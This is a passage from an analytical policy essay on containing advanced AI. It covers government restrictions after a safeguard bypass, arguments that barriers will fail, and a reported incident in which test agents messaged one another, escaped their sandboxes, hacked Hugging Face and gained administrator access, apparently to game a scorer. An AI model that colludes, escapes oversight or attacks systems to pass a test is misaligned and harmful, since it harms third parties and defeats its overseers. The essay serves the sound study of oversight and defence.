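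The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that so narrow a bypass did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested several weaker models and found that they could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that an unnamed White House official defended the controls to Politico as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

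White House officials then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, the first such request to an American company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI gave around 20 companies a preview on 26 June, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI complied with the request but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

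The restrictions did not last long. The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 in late June, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in early July, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model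 yet' after delay*.

Critics with different politics described the result in nearly the same words. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly use such power to favour a company or a political party, for example by making one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the other's.

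Legion, a legal AI start-up and customer, sued because its developers in Canada had lost access to the model, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The restriction was meant to keep one dangerous capability from spreading, but it became a common-cause failure for everyone who relied on the model.

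The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the large companies had read the rules, while the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that by 13 October the framework was still not public and it was unclear which models it covered. The two Anthropic models were back in use, but outsiders still could not tell what would trigger another suspension.

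### Concentrating creation, dividing use and oversight

Some of the dangers of a single project come from letting the people who build a model also decide who uses it and whether it is safe. A combined position would separate these powers. One project, or very few, would train the most capable models under heavy guard. Independent evaluators would test them, several institutions would have to approve each release, and many organisations would run the approved models with their own access limits.

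The June limits did almost the reverse, since several companies went on building advanced models while one administration decided who could use them. The Atlantic Council article proposes dividing that decision. CAISI would review models, and the Commerce Department could restrict one only after a written CAISI finding. Congressional committees would receive the evidence for an emergency order within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. These rules would work equally well with one developer or several.

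Dividing use is harder, because the builders have the model first. Anthropic's researchers use Fable to automate much of their own work on advanced AI, but Transformer reports that the model's safeguards stop outsiders from doing the same. Restricting this use has a safety benefit, because fewer people can speed up AI development. But the most consequential use of a model may then take place inside the company, before any release rules apply. A combined scheme would therefore have to cover internal use, for instance by letting outside overseers see what the project's staff ask the model to do and requiring joint approval for the largest research runs.

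An international laboratory is also physically vulnerable, because it has to be in some country, and that country's soldiers could seize the building whatever the charter says. The members could keep parts of the weights in different countries so that no site held a complete copy. This would make a stored model harder to seize, but a running model needs all its weights, and spreading it over several countries would make it slower and give spies more places to attack.

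Harris and Harris want an eventual "offramp" that gives ordinary Americans access to the project's capabilities. Wide use would spread the benefits and leave fewer people dependent on the goodwill of those who run the project. But it would not restore diversity, because a hundred hospitals running one model would all be exposed to the same flaws. MAGIC would leave narrow AI systems to ordinary companies, so a grid operator could at least keep an independently built forecasting program in case the shared model failed or somebody switched it off.

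## The case that barriers will fail and development should stop

Guarded laboratories, joint approvals and narrow permissions work only if their designers can foresee how an AI system might get round them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, doubt that anyone could foresee this for a superintelligence. If they are right, the number of projects building it matters little, and governments should stop its development.

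### From a missed flaw to a lost contest

In a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) opens by warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. He also sees no reason why AI should reach human-level intelligence and then stop there for ever.

A system above that level would be dangerous if it had goals that its makers did not intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would have such goals. Engineers don't write a modern AI model line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the model scores well in training, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. A model that scores well for the wrong reasons can look just like one that scores well for the right ones. Like almost any long-term goal, an unintended one would give the system a reason to protect itself, and so to defeat its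 barriers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the book's conclusion that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" leads to human extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare confining such a system with securing software, where a program can run well for years and then fail on one strange input that an attacker went looking for. Suppose a barrier correctly handles all but one in a billion possible messages. If messages arrive at random, one per second, the barrier fails about once in 32 years, but an attacker who can work out which message it mishandles can make it fail by sending that message.

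People are part of the barrier too. In his chapter, Yudkowsky imagines an AI with an internet connection that finds one person it can pay, blackmail or deceive into doing physical work for it. Starting in 2002, he tested a version of this by playing a confined AI in text conversations with five volunteers who were sure they would never release it. Three released it anyway, including one of the three who played for higher stakes. He never published the conversations, and five games with volunteers can't show how often a trained guard would give in.

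Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a failure to contain advanced AI would leave nobody able to do so. They compare the problem to building a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. A confined AI may behave well only because it is too weak to escape or hasn't had a good opportunity, so the barriers aren't really tested until a system can defeat them.

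Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, adds an argument that would apply even to a loyal system. He says people control an AI only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company, so that almost a year passes at the company in what the executive experiences as a week. The executive can sign whatever the staff submit but cannot check much of it.

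This is a serious problem for human approval, but a slow executive loses control only by letting the company act without a signature. If a grid agent proposes 10,000 switching orders a day and two organisations can check only 100, they can keep control by refusing the other 9,900, though they lose most of the agent's usefulness. Aguirre expects competition to make that choice rare, because companies that wait for signatures will fall behind those that don't. His argument depends on incentives, so a law requiring the signatures from every company would weaken it.

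Aguirre also describes one technical way developers might be able to keep control of a superintelligence. They would build it from formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to meet their specifications, and expand its abilities gradually. He thinks this would require them to reverse nearly all their present priorities.

### What the 2021 proof rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, is sometimes cited in support of the pessimists. It proves that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people.

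The proof supposes that somebody has such a checker and shows that this leads to a contradiction. Take any program T and any input I, where T does no harm while it runs. Now write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. If T finishes, do something harmful.

The new program causes harm if T finishes and none if T runs for ever. Running the checker on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. But Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can answer that question for every T and I. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to get a prediction about itself and then did the opposite. The harm checker therefore cannot exist.

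The proof does not depend on superintelligence. It applies equally to a collection of simple programs that includes spreadsheets and chess games, yet nobody concludes that a spreadsheet cannot be contained. The result concerns a single checker that must be right about every program. People can still prove that a particular program is harmless, just as they can prove that a particular program finishes.

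A gatekeeper also doesn't have to give a correct answer every time. It can refuse any program that it cannot prove safe. This has the drawback of rejecting some harmless programs, but it is compatible with Turing's result.

Access limits remove the need to predict what a program will do. The program in the proof can do harm only because step 2 has something harmful to call. On a computer with no connection to a grid's circuit breakers, step 2 cannot open one. A time limit also helps, because anyone can find out whether a program finishes within an hour by running it for an hour.

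These answers also have limits. An engineer can list the commands that open a breaker but not all the sentences that might persuade a person to open one. And a question that can be answered in principle may be impossible to answer in practice. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check them one by one. The proof is a good reason to distrust a product that claims to detect every dangerous AI, but it does not settle whether a particular barrier will hold, which depends on the barrier itself.

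### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, intending to isolate them from one another. It had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities.

The agents still needed to install ordinary software, and OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal server. That server had a limited connection to the internet and did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents began leaving messages for one another on it. They also found previously unknown flaws in it and used them to reach the internet.

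Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Some agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

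Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up.

The two accounts differ about the motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to generate the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. On either account, agents broke into another company's systems to do well on a test, without any plan to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on an AI having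 a reason to defeat its barriers, and this case shows that a badly designed test can provide one.

Some agents refused to take part. Another recognised that it might lack authority for an attack and paused, but carried on when a fellow agent, which had no authority either, posted "GO". An approval step offers no protection unless the system can check who is entitled to approve.

People had several chances to intervene. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the tests, but the on-call team advised against stopping them, saying there was no need. The agents' activity caused the shared server to fail on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found other ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI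 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

OpenAI had automated monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but it was not running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI made it after the event, with a system it had since improved.

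The independent evidence also has gaps. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They used AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read most of the about 1,300 very long transcripts they had. Their counts are approximate, but the main events also appear in OpenAI's report, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them.

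### What kind of barrier failed

The break-in is strong evidence against relying on software isolation alone. OpenAI had closed one set of flaws, and within about a day the agents had found others. The weak point was a service that all the sandboxes shared, so an engineer could have inspected any one sandbox and found nothing wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of sharing in 1975 with their principle of least common mechanism.

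But the sandboxes had a connection to the outside from the start. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security firm LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that the agents had no need for access to a server of this kind. If he is right, the agents got out through a connection that OpenAI could have left out.

The agents never faced an air gap, a physical key or a second organisation with the power to refuse. No step between the test and Hugging Face's servers required a person to do anything. The case therefore does not show how well a physical gate would hold against the same agents.

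The incident is more informative about the people in charge. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests in June but didn't, because they misjudged an alert. The agents did not have to persuade them to let the tests continue. A grid operator whose staff made the same mistake could lose the benefit of even a very good barrier.

OpenAI concluded that organisations should never assume any single control is fully robust, and should use several independent controls for each security objective. In June, its staff needed a reason to stop an activity after a severe alert. Now they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

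### A flaw that two years of review missed

The agents at OpenAI exploited ordinary software, which is full of mistakes. Cryptographers hold their work to a much higher standard, so a discovery from the same month is in some ways better evidence for the pessimists.

HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist attack by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With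 Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack harmed no users, and defenders used AI to find the flaw in time. But the attack undermines the common assumption that a design is probably sound if good experts have studied it for long enough. That matters for physical gates too, because a device that confirms an operator's approval often uses a digital signature, unlike a switch turned by hand. An attacker who can forge the signature doesn't need to touch the device.

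### Finding, reaching and using a flaw

Even if every complex system contains a flaw, a superintelligence still has to find it, reach it and use it in time, as Luuk argues. Defenders may also need to notice the attacker only once, which is left out of the idea that an attacker "needs to succeed only once".

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of setting off an alert, after which the defenders shut the system down. The attacker then has a one in six chance of succeeding before it sets off an alert. If it has to get through three such stages, one to find the flaw, one to reach it and one to use it, its chance falls to (1/6)³, or about 0.5%.

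| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of an effective alert per attempt | Chance of getting through one stage | Chance of getting through all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% | 75% |
| 1% | 0% | 100%, eventually | 100%, eventually |

The first two rows describe Luuk's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears, respectively. They disagree about how good the attacker would be, which nobody can measure for a system that doesn't exist. The last row is close to what happened at OpenAI, where alerts came but the tests continued. In Luuk's terms, the agents found the flaws and reached them. They took about three days in July to get from their rebuilt message board to Hugging Face's servers, so the defenders had time to act, but nobody used it.

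The table also assumes that the attacker has to keep probing the live system. A capable AI might instead study a copy of the software in private, where failed attempts alert nobody, and attack only once it has a working method. Keeping designs secret makes this harder, but many organisations run the same commercial products, and an attacker can obtain one.

Another reply is that the gate can be simple even when the system behind it is complicated. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, matched its specification. Large operating systems have tens of millions of lines. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and covered only what the specification described, but it shows that people can rule out whole classes of flaw in a small program. A mechanical lock on a circuit breaker has even fewer parts that could be flawed.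 The staff who hold the key are harder to verify, so persuasion remains a more plausible attack on a well-built gate than a technical trick.

Before the break-in, *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, assessed the arguments a developer might use to show that an AI system is safe enough for a particular setting. They rated isolation as strong but poorly scalable, so a developer could rely on it for a limited system but less as systems became more powerful. The events of 2026 fit that judgement. Barriers are worth building against present systems, particularly simple, physical barriers that are monitored, but the evidence gives no good reason to be confident that they would contain a superintelligence.

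### What a halt would involve

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, don't think alignment will be ready in time either. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would stop the development of superintelligence until alignment is ready, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, govern it through an executive council and recruit as many other countries as they could.

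The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

To enforce this, governments would find the existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 990 trillion operations per second, so at full speed the 16 would take two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations. They would reach 10²² in about a week, so inspectors could miss a small unapproved run. A secret cluster of 1,600 chips could break the main limit in about a week, but it would be much harder to hide.

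Limits on computing aren't enough, because better methods get more from the same number of operations. If improved algorithms made training three times as efficient each year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken 81 times as many. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan and the hardest to verify, because ideas can't be traced through shipping records as hardware can. The plan would make specific exceptions for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

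The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Aguirre's own proposal is looser. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, sets the training limit a thousand times higher and relies more on making companies pay for harm.

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | *How to not build AGI* |
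|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | 10²⁷ operations to begin with |
| Oversight below the limit | Approval and monitoring from 10²² | Advance report to an international agency from 10²² | Reports to a regulator from 10²⁵ |
| Limit on running a model | Inspectors monitor large groups of chips | Inspectors monitor large groups of chips | 10²⁰ operations per second |
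| Who decides | A council led by the US and China | A 15-member council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | National regulators, under an agreement that includes the US and China |

Under the treaty draft, a training run is approved if the agency does not answer within 30 days. Treating silence as approval is a weakness the draft shares with OpenAI's blueprint for evaluating models, but the agency, unlike the blueprint's evaluators, could extend the deadline as often as it needed.

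All these plans depend on barriers, even though their supporters expect barriers around AI to fail. But inspectors and chip controls would have to hold against companies and governments, which make decisions at human speed. That is a more familiar problem, and countries have had some success with it in nuclear arms control.

Enforcement would still be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions and visa bans, but would let members go further to disrupt a project that threatened to build superintelligence. If the project belonged to a nuclear power, trying to stop it could start a war. They argue that extinction would be worse, and that even a 10% chance of it is far more risk than governments accept from other technologies.

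That argument holds without Yudkowsky's certainty, but only if the probability is roughly that high, and estimates vary a great deal. *The Problem*, an online essay, quotes two from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. One is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, which he thought a reasonable figure to give governments. The other, from 2024, puts the existential threat at more than 50%. Neither comes from a measurement. A government that thought the figure was 0.1% might still want strict rules, but it would be much less willing to risk a war over them.

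Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Baruch's plan for atomic energy failed partly because countries disagreed about who should give something up first. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would stop at the same time, and each could check the other with its own intelligence services, but the country that was ahead would still lose its lead.

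After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of the training of its newest models to improve security, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company chose when to stop and would choose when to restart, so this is far less than MIRI wants. But it does show that a leading developer can tolerate a temporary pause.

Even a complete halt to development would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that further progress would make it less effective. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came later. A halt that began after them would have to lock away the models they ran on, or leave every hospital and grid operator to maintain its own barriers against those models.

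## The case for general resilience, and what the restrictions cost

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think hospitals and grid operators will need their own defences whatever governments decide about AI development. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that powerful AI will spread as earlier technologies did, so society should focus mainly on withstanding harm and recovering from it, which they call resilience. Resilience includes many access limits, but every limit takes time or money, often from people it does not protect.

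### Why scarcity wears off

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare this with the control of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are public knowledge, and they estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

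A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would therefore have to keep tightening its rules. It might begin with licences for large developers, then ban open-weight models, restrict paid access to closed ones and control where researchers can work. A breakthrough that made training cheap could still make all these rules ineffective. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, but doubt that they keep dangerous abilities out of reach when people can download a model or pay to use one.

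In *The Harness Gap*, Mussington (2026) makes a similar argument about software flaws. Finding and exploiting them takes a four-layer pipeline, and attackers can already build the first three layers with open-weight models and a little extra work. Vetting the newest model before release would therefore miss the real bottleneck. But Mussington's own figures suggest that the model still matters. On one test, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, compared with twice for the previous generation.

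A delay of a few months can help defenders. Suppose they get each new model six months before attackers get the same capabilities. A hospital that needs four months to replace a vulnerable records system will finish in time, while one that needs nine will be exposed for three months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help defenders prepare. They object mainly to relying on the delay as the chief defence.

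They also consider a restriction more "extraordinary" if it acts on a feared harm instead of a demonstrated one, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models nearly met all three conditions.

### Defences that work whoever has the AI

A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defence against fraudulent email at the receiving end, in spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training. These defences work equally well whether the criminal uses a stolen model, a legal one or none. They also want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, to protect against biological weapons.

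Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rougher, when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

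Resilience is much less help against a harm that nobody recovers from. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. One of their reasons is that organisations try a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, so a dangerous system would fail early. But an early failure is reassuring only if it stays inside the test, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had trusted them with real work.

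A reply called *AI is not normal technology* argues that a technology isn't necessarily ordinary just because its effects are gradual at first. It still says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders have to keep up with attackers either way. The dispute therefore does little to weaken the case for better defences, but it could weaken the case for open models, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that open releases and more competition could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend both, and want governments to be ready to change course.

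### The limits they accept

Narayanan and Kapoor are close to Luuk on access itself. They describe losing control as a two-step process in which more capable systems acquire more power and people then lose control of them. They would block the first step, whereas many people who fear superintelligence think nobody can block it and so work on the system's goals.

They treat most of the tools for doing so as ordinary engineering. These include least privilege, audits, monitoring, backups for critical components, circuit breakers, reversible actions, and fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. They reject requiring human approval for every action, because the reviewer either starts approving everything without checking or makes the product so slow that a less careful rival wins. Luuk wants approvals only for critical actions, so there is little conflict here.

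The main disagreement is over how much restriction to accept before anything has gone wrong. Luuk would build the gates in advance because the agent might be highly intelligent and hostile. Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger justification for a burdensome precaution, and expect businesses to adopt many controls on their own because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They also expect the adversary to be less capable. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. A gate guarded by two people is fairly strong if that prediction is right, but the people are its weakest part if it is wrong.

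### The price of an approval

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs five minutes to check one. If 2% of the actions need approval, the checks take 100 minutes a day. If half need approval, the checks take about 42 hours, which is more than five people can do in eight-hour shifts.

| Actions needing approval | Approvals a day | Checking time a day | Full-time reviewers |
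|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 100 minutes | 0.2 |
| 10% | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1.0 |
| 50% | 500 | 42 hours | 5.2 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 83 hours | 10.4 |

Requiring two organisations to approve each action doubles the staff time. Waiting for approval also causes delays that don't show up in averages. At 2%, a single reviewer is idle for most of the day, but if a storm produces ten requests at once, the tenth waits 50 minutes for an answer.

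The checks also miss many of the actions they are meant to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had to approve an agent's actions as it worked allowed 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task, or 40%. People who had written their own rules beforehand approved 67% of the overreaching actions that those rules referred back to them. The two groups judged different mixes of actions, so this doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

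Some users stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Programmers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when they were tired or short of time. That paper suggests that each prompt should show whether the user can undo the action.

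That makes a case for fewer and better approvals. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a filter that always blocks some dangerous actions, always allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person for approval. The filter sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. This could cut the share of actions needing approval from half to 2%, but a dangerous action wrongly sorted as low-risk gets no check.

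Whether a gate is worth its cost depends mostly on how much harm the actions it controls could do. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a five-minute check costs $5, and checking 1,000 actions costs $5,000. If one of those actions is harmful and the reviewer has a 60% chance of stopping it, the gate pays for itself when the harm would exceed about $8,300. A wrong order to a high-voltage circuit breaker could easily cost more than that, but a wrongly corrected spelling mistake would not.

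### Spare suppliers, practised staff and lost benefits

Diversity costs money even when nothing fails. A grid company that buys a second forecasting service has to pay for both, and someone has to decide which forecast to believe when they differ. Manual skills fade without practice, so keeping them takes staff time. If ten operators each spend one shift a month running the network by hand, that comes to 120 shifts a year, more than half of one full-time job.

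Forgone benefits are harder to see because no one is billed for them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a personal agent that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user has just bought, and requests a refund once the user approves. A user who denies the agent access to shopping accounts is safer but might never learn that the refund was available. For a hospital, the lost benefit could be an earlier diagnosis.

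Nobody appears to have published how much time or money isolation or approval rules take in a working organisation. The user studies count what people approve but don't measure either. The figures above are therefore only illustrations, and there is no good evidence for confident claims that containment is inexpensive or ruinously expensive. A company could measure this by running the same agent for a month with the gates and a month without them, on work where mistakes are easy to reverse.

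### Patching faster than people can test

Defenders face a dilemma when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Suppose AI tools find 50 flaws a week in a company's software, and its engineers can fix and test 30. After a year, more than 1,000 known flaws remain. The company can skip some tests and risk breaking its own systems, or it can let an AI agent write and install the fixes. The agent would then need permission to change live systems, which a containment plan would deny it. The deep access that Kapoor and Narayanan count as the defenders' advantage becomes a danger if the defender's own agent goes wrong.

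Waiting to install security patches is also risky. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that Google had found attackers using AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Each new patch therefore helps attackers target anyone who has not yet installed it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told the reporters that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

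A run of outages in November 2026 showed how much damage routine maintenance can do. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November because of a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer. Two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day.

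No common AI cause was found. The government said there was no sign of a link between the outages, and the companies said the same about their own. Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure. The only reported connection with AI is indirect and concerns the NSA. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations rushed to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not restarted properly after this patching. The agency said only that a classified network had gone offline during routine maintenance.

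Former security officials concluded that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause downtime, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*. A company can reduce that risk without giving an AI agent unrestricted access to its live systems. The agent writes a fix and tests it on a copy, and a person installs it on ten machines before the other 990. A bad fix then disables ten machines instead of 1,000, but the rest stay exposed to the original flaw a little longer.

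The outages also support the resilience view, since a spare payment route helps a bank's customers whether a bug, a criminal or an AI agent caused the failure. But some services recover more easily than others. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft on the ground, which is expensive but safe. A power grid has no equivalent safe option, because shutting it down causes the blackout its operators are trying to prevent.

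### Dots and Muse

Consumer companies were competing to give agents more access while security teams were trying to restrict it. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It can send emails and make payments through other apps, according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps* (2026). ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that holds the agent and its user's data. That should keep one person's agent away from another's data, but it does not limit what the agent does through accounts its owner has connected.

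Three weeks later, OpenAI announced its own personal agents, called Dots. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), they ran on an existing model and launched less than a day after the company had delayed a newer one over safety concerns. In Luuk's terms, OpenAI held back intelligence while handing out control.

Access to Dots grew quickly. They were first available on a $100-a-month plan, and on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The same day, Dots gained the ability to sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves each login, but Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the agent then stays signed in until the session expires. If a session lasts two weeks and the agent visits the site ten times a day,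 one approval covers 140 visits, which avoids constant prompts but means that only the first visit is checked.

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that administrators of its Enterprise workspaces had to switch Dots on during a preview, but from 18 November Dots became available unless an administrator opted out. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default in 1975, when they advised that a system should refuse access until somebody grants it. Under OpenAI's default, the agents can become available because an administrator was too busy to opt out. An employee still has to connect the agent to each app, so the change does not open every company file.

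These products do limit what agents can do. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before an agent acts. The company also says that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it. So far, companies do want some control over their agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but customers are paying for agents that do more, and when one company adds a feature, its rivals have a reason to match it. Limits also tend to be harder to add once people have arranged their work around wider access.

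### Who pays for safety

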